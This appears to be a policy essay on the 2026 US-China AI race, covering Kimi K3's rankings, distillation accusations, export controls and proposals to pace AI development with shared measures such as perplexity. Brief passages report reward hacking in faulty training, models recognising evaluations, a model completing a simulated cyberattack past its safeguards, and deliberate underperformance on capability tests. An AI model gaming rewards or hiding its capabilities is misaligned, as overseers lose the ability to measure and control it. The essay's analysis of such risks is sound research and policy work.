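Even the published results were less reassuring than Lutnick suggested. K3 completed the whole simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it. From 26 July anyone could download the model. A hospital with poor defences gains little from knowing that an American model is better at hacking. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) therefore urges officials to ask what Chinese models can do, whatever their rank. He argues that policy based on relative rankings makes people complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks; Washington showed both reactions within a week.

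By 15 September, K3 had fallen to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Its rank fell even though it was no less capable than before. Rankings also list each model separately, so a company that releases three similar versions can push a rival down three places.

### One model, several policies

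Many others used K3 to argue for their own policies. In *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*, Constantin (2026) reports that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus questioned a trillion dollars of American spending on AI. Marcus agreed that China was closing the gap but denied that regulation was the reason. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, he suggested that the United States at least consider working with China on AI.

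*China blows past America on AI* (2026), a Washington Examiner commentary against limits on open-weight models, was inconsistent about who was ahead. Its first sentence described American companies as "scrambling to catch up", but it then said that China was closing the gap.

While Sacks wanted to free American companies, supporters of export controls drew almost the opposite conclusion and wanted to slow Chinese ones. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, probably to train its models. Remler argues that closing these routes would make the next Chinese model harder to build, and openly says the aim is to "degrade" China's AI developers.

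Opponents of the controls could also cite K3. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW in *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) that chip restrictions had forced Chinese companies to become "more creative and efficient". K3's scores don't show which side is right, and Moonshot has not said which chips it used. If it trained the model on restricted Nvidia chips, stricter enforcement might have delayed K3. If it used chips from Huawei, one of its partners, the controls failed to prevent a model close to the frontier.

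### Distillation and the September advisory

The third response was to punish distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The dispute began before K3. According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In April the White House accused Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Kratsios said then that models built this way might not keep their abilities over time.

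On 21 July, five days after K3's release, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that had built their models on "theft". The next day Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, using an internal platform designed to avoid detection. Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance and attributed it to original improvements in the model's design, according to DW (2026).

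The timing suggests that most of K3's ability didn't come from Fable. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, less than seven weeks before K3 appeared. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in training, but by then it must already have built most of K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot could also have copied earlier Claude models, as Anthropic alleged in February.

The Decoder suggests the uneven scores may be a sign of distillation. Anthropic's safety filters block requests for advanced hacking, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of hacking and might do well at coding but badly at cyberattacks. This is plausible, but Moonshot might also have concentrated on coding because that is what its customers pay for. GLM-5.2 had an even lower hacking score, which fits either explanation.

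Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, proposes a narrower policy in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026). He wants the government to punish fraud and leave distillation itself alone. Every AI company distils models, often its own, and nobody could enforce a ban because any paying customer can save a model's answers and train on them. He objects to the use of fake identities and purpose-built systems to get around a company's controls. He also warns that stopping this would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress, because DeepSeek and Moonshot do serious research of their own.

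Fedasiuk first wants CAISI or another independent body to learn to verify such attacks, because the evidence so far has come from the companies that say they are victims. The government could then sanction the offenders. He would also have the government support American open-weight models and require companies to disclose which Chinese models they use. He insists that theft, "not technical achievement", should trigger sanctions. By that rule, a model's rank should not affect whether its laboratory is sanctioned.

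In *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Chan (2026) also doubts that distillation alone could have brought K3 so close to the American frontier. He points to the talent and money China has put into AI.

American security agencies gave distillation a much larger role. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from American models since 2024. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the advisory said the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction. CyberScoop reported that the agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development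 strategy.

A benchmark measures what K3 can do now, but not how much of that ability came from distillation. If most of it came from Claude, China might fall further behind once American companies blocked the copying, and today's small gap would be a poor forecast. If Chan and Fedasiuk are right, the gap would widen only a little. The extraction of billions of tokens is evidence of large-scale copying, but it doesn't show how much worse Chinese models would have been without it.

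### A lead of 12 to 24 months

Some proposals make the size of the lead a goal in itself. The most detailed is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on 14 May, two months before K3. It estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and argues that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028.

Anthropic gives several reasons for wanting such a lead. It fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use the most advanced AI for surveillance, repression and war. It expects the countries that build the best systems to set the rules for everyone else. It also worries that a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic supports AI safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks these talks would go better if America had a large advantage.

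To get there, Anthropic wants the government to stop chip smuggling and close Chinese companies' access to restricted chips in foreign data centres. It also wants tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, action against distillation and support for exports of American AI. The argument depends on computing power, and Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic answers the claim that shortages make Chinese engineers more inventive by arguing that finding better methods also takes computing power, because researchers have to run experiments.

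The target is more demanding than it looks. Suppose that Chinese models were seven months behind in the middle of 2026. After two years,

new lag = 7 + 24 − months of American progress that China covers

The lag would grow to 12 months only if Chinese developers slowed to about four fifths of the American pace, making 19 months' worth of American progress in those 24 months. It would grow to 24 months only if they slowed to less than a third of that pace, making seven months' worth. Over the previous three years they had roughly matched the American pace.

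*2028* doesn't name an index for measuring the lead, and the existing ones can differ by months. This is a serious gap, because the proposal's main goal is a numerical lead. The goal also resembles Britain's two-power standard, because it sets a line that a government can be accused of falling below. As long as the measured lead is about six months, every new Chinese model is a reason to tighten controls, and there is never a good time to slow down.

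The race models partly support Anthropic, since a comfortable leader has room to take more precautions, but only if it uses its advantage that way. *2028* also calls an overwhelming American advantage a "powerful deterrent to aggression", and says little about how Beijing might act if it believed it was about to fall permanently behind. In Fearon's terms, the United States could not easily make a credible promise to leave China alone once it was two years ahead, so China would have a reason to act earlier. Anthropic adds to that worry by claiming that armed forces can field new AI abilities in "weeks, not years".

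Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors. In his newsletter ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding, who built the 2018 index of China's AI potential, accused the company of dogmatism, including an unwillingness to consider contrary evidence. That is a little harsh, because *2028* does answer the main objection to chip controls. But it offers less on whether a large lead would make the rivalry safer.

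### How people in China read the gap

Chinese officials made more modest claims about K3 than some American headlines did. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) described K3's intelligence as "close to" that of the leading closed models. Moonshot, the city government and Lutnick agreed that American models were still ahead.

State media prefer to emphasise how fast the gap is closing. In its October article on the 3 per cent gap, China Daily quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University as saying that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek and was now two to three months behind, or roughly one generation of models. His estimate is less than half of most American ones, and the article doesn't explain how he reached it. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, told the newspaper that Chinese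 models were broadly comparable in basic capabilities and could be better at tasks in Chinese.

Some Chinese commentators care more about cost than rank. In January 2026 Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, told the World Economic Forum that the company had matched the world's leaders with 1 per cent of the resources of top American laboratories (Li, 2026, *Kimi President Zhang Yutong*). Before K3 came out, Huanqiu's *US Media: How China Is Winning the Global AI Race* summarised a *Foreign Policy* article arguing that Western leaders were preoccupied with which model was most advanced while China was building a system of cheap, open models good enough for most uses. Someone who accepts that argument can regard China as winning even if its models stay six months behind.

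The small gap also lets Beijing argue that American restrictions have failed to stop Chinese progress. But it has to reject the explanation that Chinese companies copied American models. On 27 July, the commerce ministry's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) accused Washington of making groundless claims in order to impose sanctions. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation was common in both countries. Aaj News' *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* reported that the ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" and threatened "all necessary measures" if Washington harmed Chinese interests. *Kimi K3 Distillation Claim Exposes U.S. Politicians' AI Blind Spot* (2026), in the science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, described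 accusations followed by threats as a familiar American pattern.

People closer to the technology sometimes sound more worried. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories have said a shortage of computing power could leave them further behind. Both examples come from *2028* by Anthropic, which had reason to select them. But Chinese executives have no obvious reason to exaggerate their weakness to customers.

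China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI's dangers in September. He named Claude and GPT as examples of how AI could make it easier to find and exploit flaws in computer systems, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Chen was concerned about what American models could already do to China, and a smaller gap would not remove that concern. These are all public statements, so they are better evidence of how Chinese officials want others to see the gap than of what the leadership believes in private.

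### What the rankings changed

K3's first place clearly changed what people in Washington talked about. It is much harder to find a decision that rested on it.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| White House accusation of industrial-scale distillation | April | Copying of American models |
| Commerce Department action against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | June | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence |
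| Threats of sanctions on Chinese AI companies | 21–22 July | Theft of intellectual property |
| Senator Cotton's call for export controls and a ban on contractors' use of Chinese models | 29 July | Growing use of Chinese models and the security risk |
| Khanna's questions about CAISI | 13 August | CAISI's lack of a permanent head, and a gap of perhaps three to six months |
| Advisory from three security agencies | 8 September | Distillation since 2024 |

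The first two came before K3. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld and Shepardson) reports that in the second, Lutnick acted because he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would deploy the models. Cotton (2026) mentioned alarming progress in Chinese AI but cited neither K3 nor an index, and relied more on figures on how many American companies use Chinese models. Khanna's letter is the clearest official use of a lag measured in months. He cited the lag to argue for more testing of Chinese models, though the letter only asked for information.

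The threats of sanctions are the best evidence that the ranking had an effect. Anthropic had publicly accused Moonshot of fraud in February, yet Bessent issued his threat in the week after K3 reached first place. The new allegations about Fable and GB300 chips could also explain the timing, but Moonshot would probably have attracted less attention if K3 had ranked fifteenth. K3 seems to have hastened a response that officials were already considering. Sputnik had a similar effect when it did more than any secret estimate to start the missile-gap scare.

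Sacks used the ranking to argue for weaker safety rules, but lawmakers kept proposing stronger ones. In late July, two House members, one from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require AI companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would let the government shut systems down in an emergency. thezvi notes in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill would also permanently override state rules and that much of it might not be binding. There is also no clear case of the ranking making anyone build faster, since American companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI.

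The dispute went beyond faster building and weaker safety rules in one respect, which was economic coercion. Washington threatened sanctions, and Beijing threatened to respond. Export controls also share some of the logic of preventive action when they are meant to hold China back before it catches up. The United States had imposed them in October 2022, before ChatGPT existed and before anyone was measuring China's lag on an AI leaderboard.

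## Using a shared capability measure to limit a race

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments had no agreed measure of the gap between their AI models. If they accepted the same index, they would have less to argue about, and they might even agree on a capability level that neither would exceed. Negotiators tried something similar with troops, tanks and missiles during the Cold War, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed it for AI companies.

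### The troop count in Vienna

NATO and the Warsaw Pact began talks in Vienna in October 1973 on reducing their forces in Central Europe. NATO wanted both sides to come down to a common ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops. The Pact wanted both sides to make similar cuts, which would have preserved the existing balance. The talks therefore depended on what that balance was, which the two sides never agreed on.

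In 1976 the Pact declared that it had 805,000 ground troops in the area. NATO put the number at about 960,000.

| | Ground troops | Cut needed to reach 700,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pact, by its own figure | 805,000 | 105,000 |
| Pact, by NATO's estimate | about 960,000 | about 260,000 |
| NATO, by its own figure | about 790,000 | about 90,000 |

The two sides were nearly level by the Pact's figure, so similar cuts looked fair, but NATO's figure meant that the Pact had to remove almost three times as many soldiers as NATO. The disputed 155,000 soldiers would have filled 14 Soviet tank divisions.

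Some of the difference probably came from definitions, such as whether to count soldiers who did construction work. NATO asked for a breakdown by unit to check this, but the Pact refused. NATO could not easily prove its own estimate without revealing how its intelligence services had counted.

In December 1985 NATO offered to postpone the argument over troop numbers and start with small withdrawals of American and Soviet troops, provided the Warsaw Pact accepted about 30 inspections a year. The Pact would not accept that many, and the talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty. Fearon's theory explains why the Pact's declaration of its troop numbers had so little effect. A government with too many troops would have declared the same number, and NATO could not check it.

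### Five limits and no total

New talks opened a month later and took only 20 months. In November 1990, 22 countries signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which gave each alliance the same five limits between the Atlantic and the Urals.

| Equipment | Limit for each alliance |
|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 |
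| Attack helicopters | 2,000 |

The treaty had no overall score, and neither alliance could exceed one limit by staying below another, so negotiators did not have to settle how many helicopters were worth a tank. They also left quality out of the count. The treaty defined a tank as a tracked armoured vehicle that weighed at least 16.5 tonnes and had a gun of at least 75 millimetres, and the newest tank counted the same as a worn-out one. The US Army's weapon scores would have measured fighting power better, but the two alliances would first have had to agree on them.

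Tanks are also easier to define than soldiers and harder to hide. Each country declared what it had and where, and inspectors from the other alliance could visit at short notice. The countries covered troop numbers in a separate 1992 agreement that was not legally binding.

The Soviet Union still found ways around the rules. Before signing, it moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. It also transferred three army divisions to the navy and argued that their equipment no longer counted. The other countries noticed, and the dispute delayed ratification until Moscow gave way in June 1991. Over the next few years the signatories destroyed more than 50,000 weapons.

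Better counting rules were only part of the reason for this success, because Soviet leaders had decided that they wanted smaller forces before anyone agreed on how to count them. Mikhail Gorbachev announced large Soviet withdrawals in December 1988, and the next month the Warsaw Pact published figures in which it acknowledged having nearly twice as many tanks as NATO.

In the talks on strategic nuclear weapons, the two governments had to choose between counting missile launchers and counting throw-weight, the weight a missile can carry to its target. Suppose one side has 100 missiles that carry one tonne each and the other has 60 that carry four. The first side has more launchers, but it can deliver only 100 tonnes, while the second can deliver 240. The 1972 agreement limited launchers, which satellites could count, and American critics complained that Soviet missiles were larger. The 1991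 START treaty limited launchers, warheads and throw-weight separately. Under its rules, a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. Both governments knew this rule was inaccurate, but they could apply it without inspecting every bomb bay.

### OpenAI's proposal for AI

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the leading AI companies wanted a way to slow down together. Fortune reported that more than 1,200 employees, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement in late July asking the US government to help build the tools to do so. SmarterX quotes the statement as calling for an "international effort". In September Pachocki went further and said that auditors, governments or international bodies should enforce mandatory standards, Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls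 for an AI slowdown*.

On 22 November Pachocki suggested a measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, built a broader proposal on it in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise the limits as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. For the first limit, they would look mainly at whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. They argue that common standards would protect careful companies from falling behind competitors, and mention that OpenAI's pause in September had a "real competitive cost".

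Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. A language model reads text in tokens and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity summarises how much probability it gave to the tokens that did come next:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^loss

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, p₂ to the correct second token, and so on. Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token passage probabilities of 50, 25, 50 and 25 per cent. Its loss is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.8, which means its uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gives every correct token 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

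OpenAI publishes the loss, which it also calls log-perplexity. The last two columns below assume natural logarithms, the usual choice. The probabilities are geometric means.

| Model or stage | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
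| Level at which Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki argues for the measure because it stays useful as models improve. Companies have repeatedly had to replace benchmarks that models mastered, but OpenAI has tracked perplexity for years, and new abilities have kept appearing as it fell. He thinks AI could discover much better training methods as early as 2027, faster than people could learn to monitor the results. He therefore wants a first limit that companies would not cross until they had, for example, something better than today's tools for reading a model's written reasoning.

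The weakness of such a limit is that nobody knows in advance which ability will appear at which level. Pachocki admits that this was true in the past and says he doesn't know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70. A limit of 0.70 would be easy to state but hard to connect to a particular danger, much like the 500 missiles that American analysts picked as a "substantial" Soviet force in 1957. OpenAI has not proposed a number in either essay. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki also did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

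### Kaplan's reply for Anthropic

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's loss curve, but he thinks basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks.

The first problem is that loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model earns rewards for solving problems. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the figures.

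| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on Epoch AI's scale, about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. Anthropic found the same pattern in three of its models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 130, 133 and 140 with nearly identical losses. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates the least it can probably do, but not the most.

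Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that a company could change how it trains a model so that the measured loss is worse but the finished model is no weaker, and would therefore lose almost nothing by evading the limit. It might hold back material that resembles the test until the second stage of training.

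Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. In a badly designed exercise, a model can learn to earn rewards without doing the task. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning exercises and, 凤凰网 reports, has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also points out that Anthropic's models with more pretraining do better on its automated tests for misaligned behaviour. Scores fall from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). He concedes that this evidence is less clear than it looks, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

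Kaplan would track loss along with a capability index for the finished model, direct tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors based inside the companies would check the results. He would combine these measures with Amodei's proposal that companies wait a set number of days after training a model before using it to develop a stronger one. According to Faisal, Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November.

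His figures for OpenAI's models show that loss cannot serve as the only limit. Pachocki had already conceded most of this point. One weakness he listed was that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity, and he proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". The two companies therefore disagree mainly about which measure should come first, and each prefers one that it already uses internally.

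The models in Kaplan's table date from 2024 and 2025, when companies were making most of their gains after pretraining. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but has dropped sharply since GPT-5.3. A limit on loss might restrain companies a good deal in 2027, though it would have had very little effect in 2024.

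Kaplan's alternative is not easy to measure either. The abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, according to the evaluators Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). A company that can disguise a model's loss can also train the model to fail a capability test.

### Other reactions

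OpenAI does not appear to have answered Kaplan by 5 December, the day after he published. Outside researchers had been reacting to Pachocki's essay for almost two weeks, and thezvi collects many of their comments. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on. A colleague who writes as Tenobrus doubted it was exactly right but preferred it to limits on computing power, because companies keep learning to do more with the same computers. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve was partly an artefact of how the company measured it.

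Comparing companies is harder than following one company over time. Each uses its own test text and divides text into tokens differently. Take a passage of 100 bytes. One model splits it into 25 tokens and has a loss of 0.80 per token, while another splits it into 20 and has a loss of 1.00. The first seems better, but the total is 20 in both cases, so they predicted the passage equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested reporting bits per byte instead:

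bits per byte = (loss × number of tokens) ÷ (0.693 × number of bytes)

Both models score 0.29. Microsoft used OpenAI's tokens and, with permission, OpenAI's test text, so its losses can be compared directly with OpenAI's. Its MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic used its own data, so readers can compare the shape of its curve with OpenAI's but not the height.

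### What a version between governments would need

None of these published curves includes a Chinese model. If only American companies accepted a limit, Chinese companies could overtake them, so a lasting limit would probably need the American and Chinese governments to take part.

The two sides would first need a common test that neither side's models had seen. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI's test text is a snapshot of its own private code. OpenAI could lend it to Microsoft but would hardly send it to DeepSeek, and Chinese officials would have no reason to accept a test chosen by an American company. Inspectors could instead use text written after both models had finished training.

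The two sides would still have to agree on the mixture of text used to measure perplexity. Suppose an American model has a loss of 0.80 on English text and 1.10 on Chinese, while a Chinese model has 0.90 and 0.95. With equal parts of each language, the Chinese model has the lower average loss, 0.925 against 0.95. If three quarters of the text is English, the American model leads with 0.875 against 0.913. The choice of text therefore works like the weights in any other index, even though perplexity looks like a single natural quantity.

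Inspectors would also need access to models that companies have not released. The lowest point on Anthropic's curve, for example, is a system that only the company's staff use. To measure loss, inspectors would need the pretrained model and the probabilities it assigns, and companies that sell access to finished models generally provide neither. Anyone can run the test on an open-weight model if its developer also publishes the pretrained version. American companies, which keep most of their best models closed, would therefore have to reveal more than Chinese ones.

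An experiment with one American company shows how hard it is to protect secrets during an inspection. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to judge how much AI was speeding up its research. They could publish their overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence they found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. In the German version of its report, published by uncutnews.ch as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than it should. Anthropic had invited METR in, and it would show less to inspectors from Beijing.

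Arms inspectors could count tanks without learning how to make the armour. AI inspectors could similarly bring a sealed test, watch the company run it and leave with one number. But they would also need to check that the company had run its strongest model and that its software had reported the true probabilities. To do so, they would have to examine training records, which contain the methods the company most wants to hide.

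### Hiding strength and exaggerating it

A company has a reason to exaggerate its score when it wants customers and to understate it when it is close to a limit, and it could be in both positions at once.

Exaggeration is easier to prevent than deliberate underperformance, because held-out tests guard only against exaggeration. A held-out test can show that a model is at least as capable as its score, but it can't show that the model is no more capable than that, which a limit requires. Models may make this problem worse, since Pachocki expects them to get better at noticing when they are being evaluated.

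Governments also have motives both to overstate and to understate their strength. Khrushchev exaggerated his missiles to win concessions, and if NATO's estimate was right, the Warsaw Pact understated its troop numbers at the Vienna talks to avoid larger cuts. A government that fears sabotage or export controls may want its AI to look weak, while one that hopes to deter an attack may want it to look strong. The other side therefore cannot correct for errors by assuming they all run in one direction. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already broken into its computers, in which case even an honest report of its strength would be wrong.

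### Counting chips

The European treaty worked partly because it limited objects that inspectors could find, and the nearest equivalent in AI is the chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit how many calculations a developer may use to train a model. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what they were used for, so no government would have to accept another's capability scores. Laws would also ban the most dangerous research.

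Limiting training computation has the same weakness as counting launchers, because developers keep getting more from each chip. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some at the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. Faisal writes that this was far less than outsiders had assumed. A government that had based a limit on those outside estimates would have set it too high to have any effect. The proposed agreement's drafters accept that better methods could undermine it, and their ban on research is partly meant to prevent that.

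Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit only the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, so they could freely use the rest for safety. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects, and they would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI development. They accept some inaccuracy, as in START's bomber rule, to get a rule that reasonable experts can apply in the same way.

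### Whether agreement on a number would be enough

A shared measure can help only governments that already want to stop. In one situation that Roussel and colleagues model, both states would rather pause together than race, but each fears that the other will continue in secret. Good verification could solve that problem, but it would not help two states that fear losing the race more than they fear a catastrophe. The governments negotiating in Vienna in the 1970s lacked good verification and had little desire for large cuts, but both had changed by 1990.

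Qian doubts that an index would reassure Washington even if Beijing accepted it. American evaluations have consistently ranked Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington keep saying that China is catching up or winning. When the scores favor the United States, they worry about what the scores leave out, such as China's energy supply or a breakthrough it may be keeping secret.

The United States might also be able to slow down without an agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China's lag would roughly double, to 13 or 14 months, if Chinese companies could not learn from American models. If American companies released their models later, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, so the gap might stay about the same. The article also predicts that limiting American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not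 eliminate it. An American government that accepted this estimate would have less need for inspections in China, but the estimate depends on how much Chinese companies gain from distillation, which is disputed.

The United States and China have discussed AI but have not agreed to measure it together. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which requires no capability index. That month, the United States, Britain and other countries launched a network of AI safety institutes, without China as a founding member. The network's first joint exercise tested an open-weight model from Meta, partly to learn why different laboratories get different results from the same tests. thezvi's *AI #167* reported that American and Chinese officials were discussing restrictions on access to powerful models in May 2026. A month later,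 thezvi's *AI #172* reported that the US government had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. CAISI did publish results for two Chinese models in July, but the US government's reluctance to publish its measurements means it is probably not close to sharing them with China.
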